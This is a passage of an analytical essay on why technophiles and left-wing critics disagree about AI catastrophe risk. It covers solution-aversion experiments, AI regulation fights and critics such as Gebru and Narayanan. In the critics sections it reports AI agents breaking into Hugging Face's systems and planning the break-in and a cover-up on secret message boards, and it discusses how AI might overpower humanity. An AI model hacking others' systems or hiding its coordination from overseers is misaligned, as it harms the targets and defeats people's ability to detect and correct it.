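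The number of believers should similarly be given less weight, because a thousand people who learned an argument from the same forum are weaker evidence for it than a thousand who reached it independently. Their reasons may still be good, and an outsider can examine those reasons without knowing how the people are connected.

Douglas and Wildavsky ended *Risk and Culture* by asking for resilient central institutions. Hacking replied that in a world of fast-changing technology, one could equally well draw the opposite conclusion, that people need more and more small, alarmed groups to notice new dangers before it is too late.

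All of this applies to sceptics. Tansey and O'Riordan describe the established center as also biased, since it tends to keep moral questions out of its decisions. Students in a department that has ridiculed the idea of AI catastrophe for twenty years have a reason to do the same. People in the companies face pressure to give good news. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If a colleague's confident denial is three times as likely when AI is safe as when it is not, it should lower a 10% estimate of the risk to about 4%. But if the colleague would have denied the danger anyway, because their peers do, the denial shouldn't change the estimate.

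## Does the proposed remedy decide which technology enthusiasts worry?

Some technology enthusiasts may find it harder to accept the proposed remedies for AI catastrophe than to accept that AI might soon kill everyone. In 2010 the usual proposal was more research by engineers. By the spring of 2023, proposals included a government licence for every large AI system and a worldwide halt. Some psychologists think that people judge whether a danger is real partly by whether they like the remedy. If so, the change in remedies might have divided technology enthusiasts who had read the same arguments and liked most of the same technologies.

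### Experiments on climate change

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested the idea in four studies. In one experiment, Americans read a scientific forecast of global warming together with a text that favoured either government regulation or free-market innovation as the response. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as forecast, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats' answers hardly differed between the two texts. The proposed remedy is not evidence of how much the planet will warm if nobody acts, so it should not have affected the estimate.

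The effect is not limited to Republicans. In the fourth study, on crime, supporters of gun control gave lower estimates of the problem when the proposed solution was to relax gun laws.

Dan Kahan's group tested roughly the same idea in a larger experiment, with about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues reasoned that hierarchical individualists dismiss climate science because it seems to condemn commerce and industry, which they prize. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the environment on a large scale to offset warming, for example by spraying reflective particles into the air. Because this solution relies on human ingenuity, the researchers expected hierarchical individualists to find climate evidence less threatening when it was presented alongside geoengineering.

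Each participant first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists demanded tighter limits on carbon dioxide. In another, they called for investment in geoengineering. The third, given to the control group, was about property developers paying for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same article, which reported that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought, and judged whether the research was sound.

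Hierarchical individualists rated the research 0.17 standard deviations higher after the geoengineering story than after the one about emission limits, while egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. The gap between the two groups was therefore about 0.37 standard deviations smaller after the geoengineering story. This is evidence against the view that only the political right reacts to remedies. It also suggests that people who distrust industry may doubt a danger when the proposed remedy is more technology, which might apply to some left-wing critics of AI companies.

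The result is weaker than it first looks. The gap after the geoengineering story was about the same as in the control group, which read about traffic lights. In the American sample, the story about emission limits widened the gap. The stories also differed in more than the remedy, since the one about limits had pictures of smokestacks and a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner. The experiment mostly affected how people judged one piece of research. The gap in their beliefs about the danger of climate change did not differ significantly between the three groups.

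Kahan's group published the study in 2015 as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*. Skuce (2015) objected in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* that the study misdescribed geoengineering to participants. The news story did present the technology as more effective than stricter emission limits, while most specialists see it as a risky supplement to those limits, so participants may have responded to an easy solution that does not exist.

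### Mixed results since then

Later experiments have partly reproduced the effect. In September 2020, researchers showed 438 Americans a one-minute video that presented either government rules or market competition as the way to control COVID-19, then asked them how many people would die by the end of the year. Conservatives gave higher estimates after the market video, but only for a scenario in which people followed public health guidelines. Strong supporters of free markets did so only for a scenario in which people ignored the guidelines. These results partly support solution aversion, though a robust effect should have appeared in both scenarios.

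Malcolm Fairbrother's *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science* (2016) reports that in Britain, reading about geoengineering had no effect on most people's trust in climate science, but raised trust among conservatives who had first answered a question about paying taxes on polluting energy. Perhaps the tax question reminded them of a remedy they disliked, and geoengineering then offered an alternative.

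Other results are less encouraging. Zhou (2016) gave Republicans a paragraph meant to appeal to them, which linked climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or natural disasters, and they became more opposed to government action. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) found that information about geoengineering raised Americans' support for a carbon tax, but the increase came from people with egalitarian and communitarian values, who had no aversion to overcome. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions*, surveyed 2,509 Americans and found no average effect on support for cutting emissions. Support rose by about 0.12 standard deviations among people who had not been very concerned about warming, but the difference between them and everyone else could have been due to chance.

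Most of these studies measured support for a policy rather than belief in a danger, so they are not strict replications. The researcher Graham Dixon still thinks free-market beliefs are the way to reach conservatives who doubt climate science, as he said in an interview with the Niskanen Center. A disliked remedy probably makes some people more sceptical, but the effect is small and does not appear reliably, so it is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement about AI.

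### How the remedy for AI changed

In the 2000s, the people who feared superhuman AI wanted researchers to work out how to make it safe before anyone built it. This would need money from philanthropists and time from a few gifted mathematicians, but nobody would have to close a company or get government permission. According to one member of the Effective Altruism Forum, Bay Area rationalists had such a low opinion of government that they expected it to do nothing about AI.

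In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It asked governments to impose the pause if companies refused. A week later, Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt, in which governments would track computer chips and be prepared to bomb an illegal data centre. In May Sam Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models.

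A technophile who had believed in the danger since 2010 could still agree with all the old evidence in 2023 but find the belief much harder to hold. How much harder depended on what they thought of the state. Someone who trusts government to license drugs and aircraft would see a licence for AI as an ordinary nuisance, while someone who thinks regulators have stifled nuclear power and medicine would see it as giving those regulators control of the most important technology in history.

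If solution aversion affects technophiles' estimates of the danger, then before 2023 those estimates should have had little to do with their opinions about state power. Since then, the estimates of those who distrust the state should have fallen relative to those of other technophiles. They should fall most when the proposed remedy is a halt and hardly at all when it is voluntary research.

"State power" here should mean government control over what companies build. The technology founders surveyed by Broockman and colleagues favoured redistribution but not regulation, so they might readily accept that AI is dangerous if the remedy were a tax on AI companies. Opinions about government control should be a much better predictor of which enthusiasts worry than opinions about the welfare state.

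The AI Impacts surveys of researchers offer a rough check. Estimates of the danger rose between 2023 and December 2024, by which time pauses and licences had been in the news for well over a year. If these proposals made researchers doubt the danger, something else outweighed that effect. Rapid progress in AI could easily have outweighed it, and an average can hide a minority whose estimates fell.

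AE Studio found that researchers' liberty scores helped to predict their views on a slowdown, which comes closer to the prediction. But it did not report whether researchers with high liberty scores favored or opposed a slowdown, and even that would show only who dislikes the remedy, not who doubts the danger.

### Andreessen and the accelerationists

Marc Andreessen fits the prediction about as well as anyone. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he argues that fear of a murderous AI is a category error, because AI is a machine that people build and own, and it has no desires. He also attacks the proposed remedies, using a distinction from the history of Prohibition between "Baptists", who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and "bootleggers", who wanted the ban because it would make them rich. He thinks both kinds of people are raising the alarm about AI, and that the bootleggers are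 company heads who hope regulation will protect them from competitors.

The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which followed in October, is more sweeping. It says that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls this a form of murder. Its list of enemies includes existential risk, central planning and the precautionary principle, which holds that makers should show a technology to be safe before they release it. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a more measured essay from the same side of the debate, grants that many critics of AI are levelheaded, but calls talk of extinction a scare tactic to push policymakers into extreme steps against progress.

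All three texts express both doubt about the danger and dislike of the remedy, as solution aversion implies. But they cannot show which came first, because someone who had concluded on other grounds that AI cannot want anything would also oppose a halt. Andreessen would be a case of solution aversion only if he had taken the danger more seriously when the proposed remedy was research, and he is not known to have done so.

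A proposed remedy can also be a sensible reason to doubt a warning. If the people who warn of a danger would gain power or money from the response, their warning is weaker evidence that the danger is real. This bootlegger argument doesn't depend on any psychological bias, but it applies poorly to academics such as Hinton and Bengio, who had little to gain from licences.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and fears catastrophe himself, offered another explanation in *The Dial of Progress* (2023). He suggested that Andreessen and some like-minded writers see politics as a single dial, which society turns towards progress or away from it. An exception for AI would then strengthen the people who block nuclear plants and new housing. On this account, they judge such an exception by its effect on every other technology. They might also argue against the danger more confidently in public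 than in private, but nobody can check this from their essays.

The accelerationist movement, e/acc, began online in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The movement opposes central control of AI and wants many competing systems, as one would expect from people who hate the proposed remedies. But some early e/acc writers also disclaimed any particular loyalty to biological life. People who would accept machines as humanity's successors do not need to deny that machines might replace us. Solution aversion explains why people disbelieve in a risk, while these writers disagree partly about whether the outcome would be bad.

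Peter Thiel's case is more informative because he changed sides. He funded Yudkowsky's institute when it hoped to build a safe superintelligence. *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023), an essay critical of Thiel, quotes him telling the Oxford Union that universities had stagnated because people there had come to think science and technology "just too dangerous". In a 2025 New York Times interview, he warned that fear of such risks could lead people to accept a world government. He backed the cause while it meant building something and left when it meant stopping, which is close to what the prediction describes. But the institute had also become far more pessimistic, and Thiel may have left because he found its new forecasts unconvincing.

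### Buterin's search for a remedy he could accept

Vitalik Buterin distrusts concentrated power at least as much as Andreessen, and has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10%. In *My techno-optimism* he answered both the accelerationists and the advocates of a halt with "d/acc", where the d stands mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised and democratic. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others, such as air filters and vaccines against pandemics, secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true. Progress in defence would make the world safer without anyone having to decide who may build what.

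This remedy suits an individualist well, and its appeal is consistent with the geoengineering experiment. But Buterin took the danger seriously before he looked for a response he could accept. Solution aversion predicts that a person with his politics would have doubted the danger instead.

Some readers of d/acc replied that imperfect defences would only delay a superhuman AI. Buterin partly accepted this. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), he proposed making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If this proved too weak, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new permission every week. The permission would cover all such chips or none, so officials could not favour one company or country.

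That is a very coercive measure for a critic of state power to propose, even if the all-or-nothing rule removes the part he would dislike most. He still held the belief after changing his proposed remedy twice.

An American writer on AI policy provides a similar but milder case. He rejects most extinction scenarios but makes an exception for engineered diseases, and remarks that the remedy is stronger biosecurity, which he supports anyway. He supports it because he already worried about pandemics, so his belief in the danger may well have led him to favor the remedy, even though he seems to accept only the danger whose remedy he likes.

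### Companies and investors on actual laws

California's bill SB 1047 led people in the industry to take sides in 2024. It would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and to be able to shut those models down. It would also have let the state sue these developers over catastrophic harm. Andreessen's investment firm and Meta campaigned against it. OpenAI also opposed it, arguing that the federal government should make such rules, although Altman had called for a licensing requirement a year earlier.

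Anthropic asked legislators to remove two parts of the original bill: a proposed new agency and the power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. After amendments, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. More than 100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, some of them against their employers' position. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that Anthropic endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

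In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Many technology investors welcomed the idea. Amodei argued against it in The New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That October, David Sacks, an investor who was then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it. By 2026 the two sides were financing rival political groups, and Andreessen's firm and Brockman were among the main donors to Leading the Future.

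Technophiles have therefore split over regulation, roughly as predicted. But organisations' positions on regulation do not match their views on whether AI is dangerous. OpenAI's leaders have called superhuman AI a possible threat to human existence and still opposed a law meant to reduce that threat. Anthropic is more worried than most, but it too wanted a weaker bill than the one proposed.

Elon Musk fits the prediction less well. He is hostile enough to government to have run a programme to shrink the American state in 2025, yet he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and supported SB 1047, which would have applied to his own AI company. Less famous people combine the same views. In the LessWrong discussion *Who is advocating for regulations?*, one commenter defends libertarians who want the government to regulate AI because they fear extinction. The commenter argues that telling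 them regulation centralises power is irrelevant unless one also shows that the centralised power would do more damage by their own standards. These libertarians generally dislike regulation but accept it for AI, much as someone who believes the no-second-try argument should.

As with individualism and worry, a few such exceptions do not refute a tendency.

### Would money predict the same split?

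Commercial interest explains much of this without reference to values. Investors in hundreds of young AI companies lose money if new rules slow the industry. Meta gave away the weights of its models, the numbers that make them work, and could not have shut down copies on other people's computers. A leading company that already publishes safety plans loses little when the law requires everyone to do so. Each company can be expected to resist the clause that would cost it the most, even if its fears are sincere.

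Self-interest doesn't explain every case either. The employees who supported SB 1047, and many of the 1,100 people who signed the 2026 statement on slowing AI, owned or hoped to own shares that could have lost value in a slowdown. Musk might have supported SB 1047 to hold back OpenAI, but the bill would have burdened his company too.

Most disputes so far do not distinguish between the two explanations, because the laws in question both extended state power and cost companies money. Other proposals would do only one of these.

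| Proposal | Extends state power | Costs the leading AI companies money |
|---|---|---|
| Licences that newcomers struggle to get | A lot | Little, and may protect them |
| Full liability for damage, settled in ordinary courts | Little | A lot |
| A halt to training larger models | A lot | A lot |
| Grants for safety research | Little | Little |

Individualists in the leading companies should reject the licences and accept liability if values matter most, and do the opposite if money matters most. Their views on a halt or on research grants would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same answer.

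Preferences about regulation are different from beliefs about risk, but studies of the public show how easily the two get confused. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between packages of AI rules. Those who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity had a much stronger preference for safety over innovation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) assumes that perceived risk and trust affect support for regulation. That is the natural reading, but the causation could also run the other way, since solution aversion would lead people who dislike regulation to talk themselves out of believing in the risk.

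*Governing Artificial Intelligence* offers a useful model for research on technologists because it measured interests and values separately. People who expected AI to harm them personally were more supportive of safety rules. People with internationalist attitudes preferred international rules to national ones, while nationalists had little preference between them. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 American voters how likely existential and other AI risks were, and who should manage them. Both groups preferred international institutions to governments or companies. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts are widely averse to strong remedies, although 120 people are too few to compare the individualists among them with the rest.

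An experiment could settle the direction of causation. Software engineers would first answer Kahan's questions on individualism and say whether they own shares in an AI company. One group would then read a news story in which experts call for a licensing agency, and a second would read one in which experts call for Buterin's kind of decentralised defence. A third would read an unrelated story, because Kahan's study needed such a control group to show that the remedy that suited people's values did not help. All three groups would then read the same evidence about loss of control over AI and estimate the chance of catastrophe.

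If the licensing story lowers estimates mainly among individualists, whether or not they own shares, then values explain the effect, whereas a drop mainly among shareholders, whatever their politics, is due to financial interest. Researchers would need about 540 individualists in each experimental group to have a good chance of detecting a shift as small as the 0.17 standard deviations that Kahan's team found. They would need more to show that individualists respond differently from everyone else. There are too few alignment researchers for a study of that size, but it could be done with software engineers.

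Many technologists wrote about superhuman AI on public mailing lists and blogs in the years before 2023, when neither licences nor large fortunes were at stake. Researchers could also compare what each person said then with what they said later, and note when they acquired a stake in an AI company. If a libertarian with no such stake took the danger seriously in 2012 but dismissed it soon after the calls for a halt, that would be better evidence for solution aversion than anything Andreessen has written.

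## Why critics of AI companies often doubt the catastrophe

Cultural theory also has trouble explaining why some people do not fear AI catastrophe. Egalitarians distrust big companies and want the makers of a technology to prove that it is harmless, so they should be the first to believe that a few rich firms are risking everyone's lives. But several of the best-known critics of those firms reject the idea, and some consider the warning itself one of the industry's offences.

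Nobody seems to have given these critics Kahan's questionnaire, so calling them egalitarians is a judgement based on what they write. Their reasons for doubt also differ. Some think AI is much weaker than its makers claim, while others expect powerful AI but think people will be able to stop it from killing everyone. Still others object mainly to the purposes the warning serves, which they can do without taking a view on how great the danger is.

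### Doubts about what AI can do

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published a paper that called language models "stochastic parrots" because they produce likely sequences of words without understanding them. Gebru left Google in a dispute over the paper. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, cited the paper in its open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

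Bender, Gebru and their colleagues did not welcome the citation. In a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, they called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary and complained that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing: exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to describing software as a mind, because people then trust its output and blame the machine instead of its builders when something goes wrong.

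They did agree with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking AI-generated media, and they wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. Solution aversion therefore explains little here, since they rejected the argument for a pause even though a pause would have cost the companies they criticise a great deal of money.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later attacked the origins of the catastrophe story. They coined the name TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the ambition to build human-level AI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and argues that supporters of this ambition use the language of safety to evade accountability. Torres thinks effective altruists and accelerationists have nearly the same vision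 of the future.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. It does reflect a shared history, since many members of the movements it covers once read the same mailing lists. But it also groups people who want to halt AI with people who want to build it as fast as possible. And the origins of a belief, like the friendships of the people who hold it, are poor evidence against it.

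The claim about AI's abilities has held up less well than the list of harms. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes how the parrot image spread through left-wing magazines until many writers treated AI as autocomplete and considered the question settled. The article compares this to arguing that carbon dioxide cannot warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04% of the air. In both cases, people take a description of how something works as proof that its effects must be small.

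In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Whether such systems understand anything is still debatable, but an agent can break into a website without understanding it in any deep sense. The parrot argument is therefore now a weak reason to expect AI to be harmless, though the break-in does not show that AI is about to kill everyone.

### Powerful AI without extinction

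Other sceptics grant that AI may become extremely capable. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that someone builds a superintelligence, and ask how it could wipe people out. They write that one species drives another to extinction by competing for the same resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that intelligence does not decide the outcome. In the Late Devonian period, for example, the spread of plants probably helped to kill off three quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

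Richards and colleagues argue that AI cannot yet do any of these things to people. It depends on humans to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive. That would change only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to shipping. They think this is a long way off, and that each step towards it would be a checkpoint where people could see the danger growing and intervene. Autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint. The best preparation for an AI that tried to talk people into building what it needed would be to tackle the manipulation and fraud that people already commit with AI.

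The argument about dependence is reasonable, but it assumes that an AI able to kill people would first work out what it needed to survive. The checkpoints also help only if people notice them. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face planned the break-in, and then a cover-up, on secret message boards they had built. Investigators later read tens of thousands of messages the agents had left there, so in this case people found out in time. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, fears that future swarms may cover their tracks better.

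Richards and colleagues are not typical critics of the industry. One of them, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, and they complain that many people in AI ethics dismiss progress in AI altogether.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor became known for *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI products that do not work as advertised. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" to reject the idea, found in both hopeful and fearful forecasts, that it is something like a separate species, not to suggest that it is unimportant.

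In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. AI may discover drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a better way to test drugs. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they are trying to measure it. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written.

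These bottlenecks are a strong reason to doubt that AI will cure every disease in a few years, but a weaker reason to doubt a catastrophe, because an AI system could still break into the computers of a hospital that has delayed adopting AI. Kapoor and colleagues answer this partly by calling for many kinds of defence, centred on resilience, with efforts to align AI models as only one part.

Wildavsky also recommended what he called resilience as the alternative to central control. Kapoor and colleagues likewise criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. An individualist could accept most of this, so a person who exposes false advertising by AI companies is not necessarily an egalitarian. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore weak evidence that the theory fits badly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*,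 Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that worldviews make the debate difficult, but by worldviews they mean assumptions about how technology changes society, not preferences about how society should be organised.

### Who gains from the warning

Cultural theory offers an explanation for why the more clearly egalitarian sceptics doubt the catastrophe. People judge a warning partly by whom it blames and whom it honours. Someone who says that AI may soon overpower humanity implies that its makers are doing the most important work in history, and that the public should listen to them. An egalitarian who accepted the warning would be giving AI's makers credit that egalitarians think they don't deserve.

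Many critics make this complaint openly. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, argues that insiders who predict extinction are claiming that their work deserves unprecedented investment. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond everyone else's understanding. He thinks both enthusiasts and doomers promote it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds that talk of a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to overlook data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

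The warnings probably don't help the companies much. Investors did put a lot of money into AI while its makers were predicting disaster. But Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complains in Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* that the "doomer narrative" has done a lot of damage and is scaring people away from investing. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that the warnings have led politicians to call for pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. The article concludes that if the warnings are marketing, they are a massive failure. The cultural explanation could still be right, because it only requires critics to believe that the companies benefit.

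Two facts suggest that resentment is not the whole explanation. First, Bender's doubts are older than the dispute. In 2020, before most people had heard of language models, Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text could not learn meaning. Their reasons came from linguistics and had nothing to do with who would profit. Second, egalitarians are not the only people who suspect the companies' motives. Andreessen also accuses company heads of stoking fear for profit, although he thinks they want protective regulation and Seymour thinks they want investment.

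In *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, the journalist Jesse Singal accuses Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna of letting moral outrage distort their view of how useful AI is. This is plausible, but one could say the same of anyone who dislikes a product and thinks it works badly. The writer Osita Nwanevu gave Singal a more practical reason to care whether AI can really think, which is that the answer affects how many jobs AI can replace.

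An experiment could separate resentment from doubts about the evidence. Researchers would give egalitarians the same report of AI agents escaping control, telling half that the warning came from a company executive and half that it came from a trade union. The union's version should be more convincing if resentment matters, but the source should make little difference if egalitarians doubt the warning only because they think the evidence is weak.

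### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The critics' most common practical objection is that fear of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in the first half of 2024. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter.

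The headlines about existential risk made people take it more seriously, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first of three studies, that concern rose slightly. The second study found one sign of a reduction, with people who had read about extinction rating the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest study. Participants in that study thought present harms much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

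This is good evidence against the idea that people can worry about only one kind of harm at a time. But Richards and colleagues were more concerned with institutions. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year and researchers have limited time, so a legislature might neglect biased software even if voters still cared about it. Reading five headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that safety fears "completely hijacked" the policy debate in September 2026, as they seem to do about once a year. To show that these fears displace work on present harms, someone would have to count the hearings, laws and grants lost as a result.

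At least one large policy, President Biden's executive order on AI, covered both present harms and possible catastrophe. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against corporate power, praised the order's protections against algorithmic racism and its attention to potentially catastrophic uses of AI in an October 2023 statement, *Biden’s New Executive Order Is a Commendable First Step In Regulating AI*.

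### How good is the complaint about evidence?

Most of these critics say they are sceptical because the evidence is weak. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) support this view with a review of the academic literature. They searched two databases for work on AI and existential risk, found 233 items and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers. Many of the papers made bold claims with little support, and a considerable number defined dangerous AI by consciousness or other inner states that nobody can measure. Few considered the power of large companies or the infrastructure AI needs.

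The review leaves out blogs, books and preprints, where much of the debate takes place. Alignment researchers often avoid journals, so the 81 papers may not include their best arguments. Bareis and colleagues also ran their search in September 2024, almost two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

Narayanan and Kapoor object more specifically that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy, an argument they made in a 2024 essay listed in *At a glance*, a guide to their essays. The wide spread of researchers' estimates supports them. But if nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can be confident that it is negligible. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a Nature editorial that called for an end to talk of AI doomsday, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

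Richards and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a version of Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. But the loss does not have to be infinite, since a one-in-a-thousand chance that eight billion people die amounts, on average, to eight million deaths. To dismiss the danger on these grounds, a sceptic has to show that the probability is far below one in a thousand, and cannot do so just by doubting other people's estimates.

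The complaint about evidence is therefore a good reason to be uncertain about the risk, but not to dismiss it confidently. It also does not explain why critics with similar politics disagree about the same evidence. The Nation, which Transformer criticised for an article comparing AI's knowledge to a calculator's, told its readers after the summer's attacks to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". Jacobin and The Intercept, which are also left-wing, ran their articles against doomsaying in the same month.

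### Egalitarians who fear catastrophe

Some prominent egalitarians do believe the warning. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, probably the most famous left-wing politician in the United States, cited Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

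Critics of AI companies have also begun to work with people who fear catastrophe. In 2025 consumer groups and AI safety groups both campaigned against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits were the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI; Public Citizen and the child safety group Heat Initiative, which were best known for opposing corporate abuses; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

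Their complaint relies heavily on statements by company leaders. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the complaint cites Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Amodei's more recent warning of disaster. Seymour treats such remarks as boasts, but the plaintiffs treat them as admissions that the companies knew their products were unsafe. They argue that selling such products violates California's unfair competition law.

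The plaintiffs also combine present and future harms. In the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, the head of the Heat Initiative discusses both chatbots that push children towards suicide and systems that nobody may be able to control. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen speaks of risks to "civilization itself". These statements don't show how likely the plaintiffs think extinction is, and lawyers use whatever argument may persuade a judge.

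Cultural theory can explain the alliance quite well. In 2023 the usual story was about a machine with its own goals, with the companies in the background. By late 2026 campaigners were describing reckless billionaires who had ignored their own staff, a story egalitarians should find much easier to believe. But the evidence had changed too, because AI agents had begun to break into other organisations' computers. Public Citizen's praise for the 2023 order also shows that at least one group was willing to take catastrophic uses seriously before those attacks.

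Not all of the lawsuits come from egalitarians. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida's attorney general, a Republican, asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A hierarchist would similarly want a dangerous technology to be properly supervised.

### Four combinations, all occupied

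If worldview decided who fears AI catastrophe, individualists would be sceptical and egalitarians concerned. The other two combinations would be nearly empty.

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Leans individualist | Vitalik Buterin | Marc Andreessen |
| Leans egalitarian | Bernie Sanders, Public Citizen | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender |

These placements rely on public statements by people whose views on AI were already known, so they have the same weakness as Thompson's account of the Brent Spar. They also don't show how common people like Buterin and Bender are. No survey has counted them, and if they are rare, the theory could still be right about a tendency.

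Cultural theory does better at predicting whom people blame. Gebru and Sanders both blame rich companies, while Andreessen and Buterin both worry about concentrated control of AI. Its account of global warming was similar, with egalitarians and individualists blaming different culprits. But used this way, the theory explains how people describe a danger they already believe in without explaining why they believe in it.

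Sanders and Bender also disagree about whom to trust. Sanders cites Hinton as a leading scientist whose fears Congress should heed. Bender objects that journalists treat people in the industry as the experts on AI and put its critics in a "sceptics box". In Kahan's experiments, people with opposed values disagreed about who counted as an expert, but Sanders and Bender appear to have much the same values.

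## Explanations that do without worldviews

Sanders and Bender may disagree about AI catastrophe because they expect different things from AI. Someone who thinks machines will outperform people at every task within ten years has more to fear than someone who expects slightly better search engines, regardless of their views on markets or equality. Researchers may also differ in how well they know the arguments for the danger, or in why they went to work on AI. If such differences determine who is worried, fear among pro-technology individualists needs no special explanation.

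### Expecting powerful AI

People who see great benefit in a technology usually see little risk in it, but many AI researchers expect great benefits from AI and also think it could cause disaster. This could be because they expect AI to become extremely powerful, which is a reason to expect both. Technophiles often expect fast progress, so some of them would naturally be among the most frightened.

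Experts' estimates depend on how fast they assume AI will improve. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity, the median estimate was five times as high if progress was rapid as if it was slow. The same panel gave both answers, so differences in values cannot explain that gap.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more intensive study from April and May 2023. The study brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, debated online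 and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's views.

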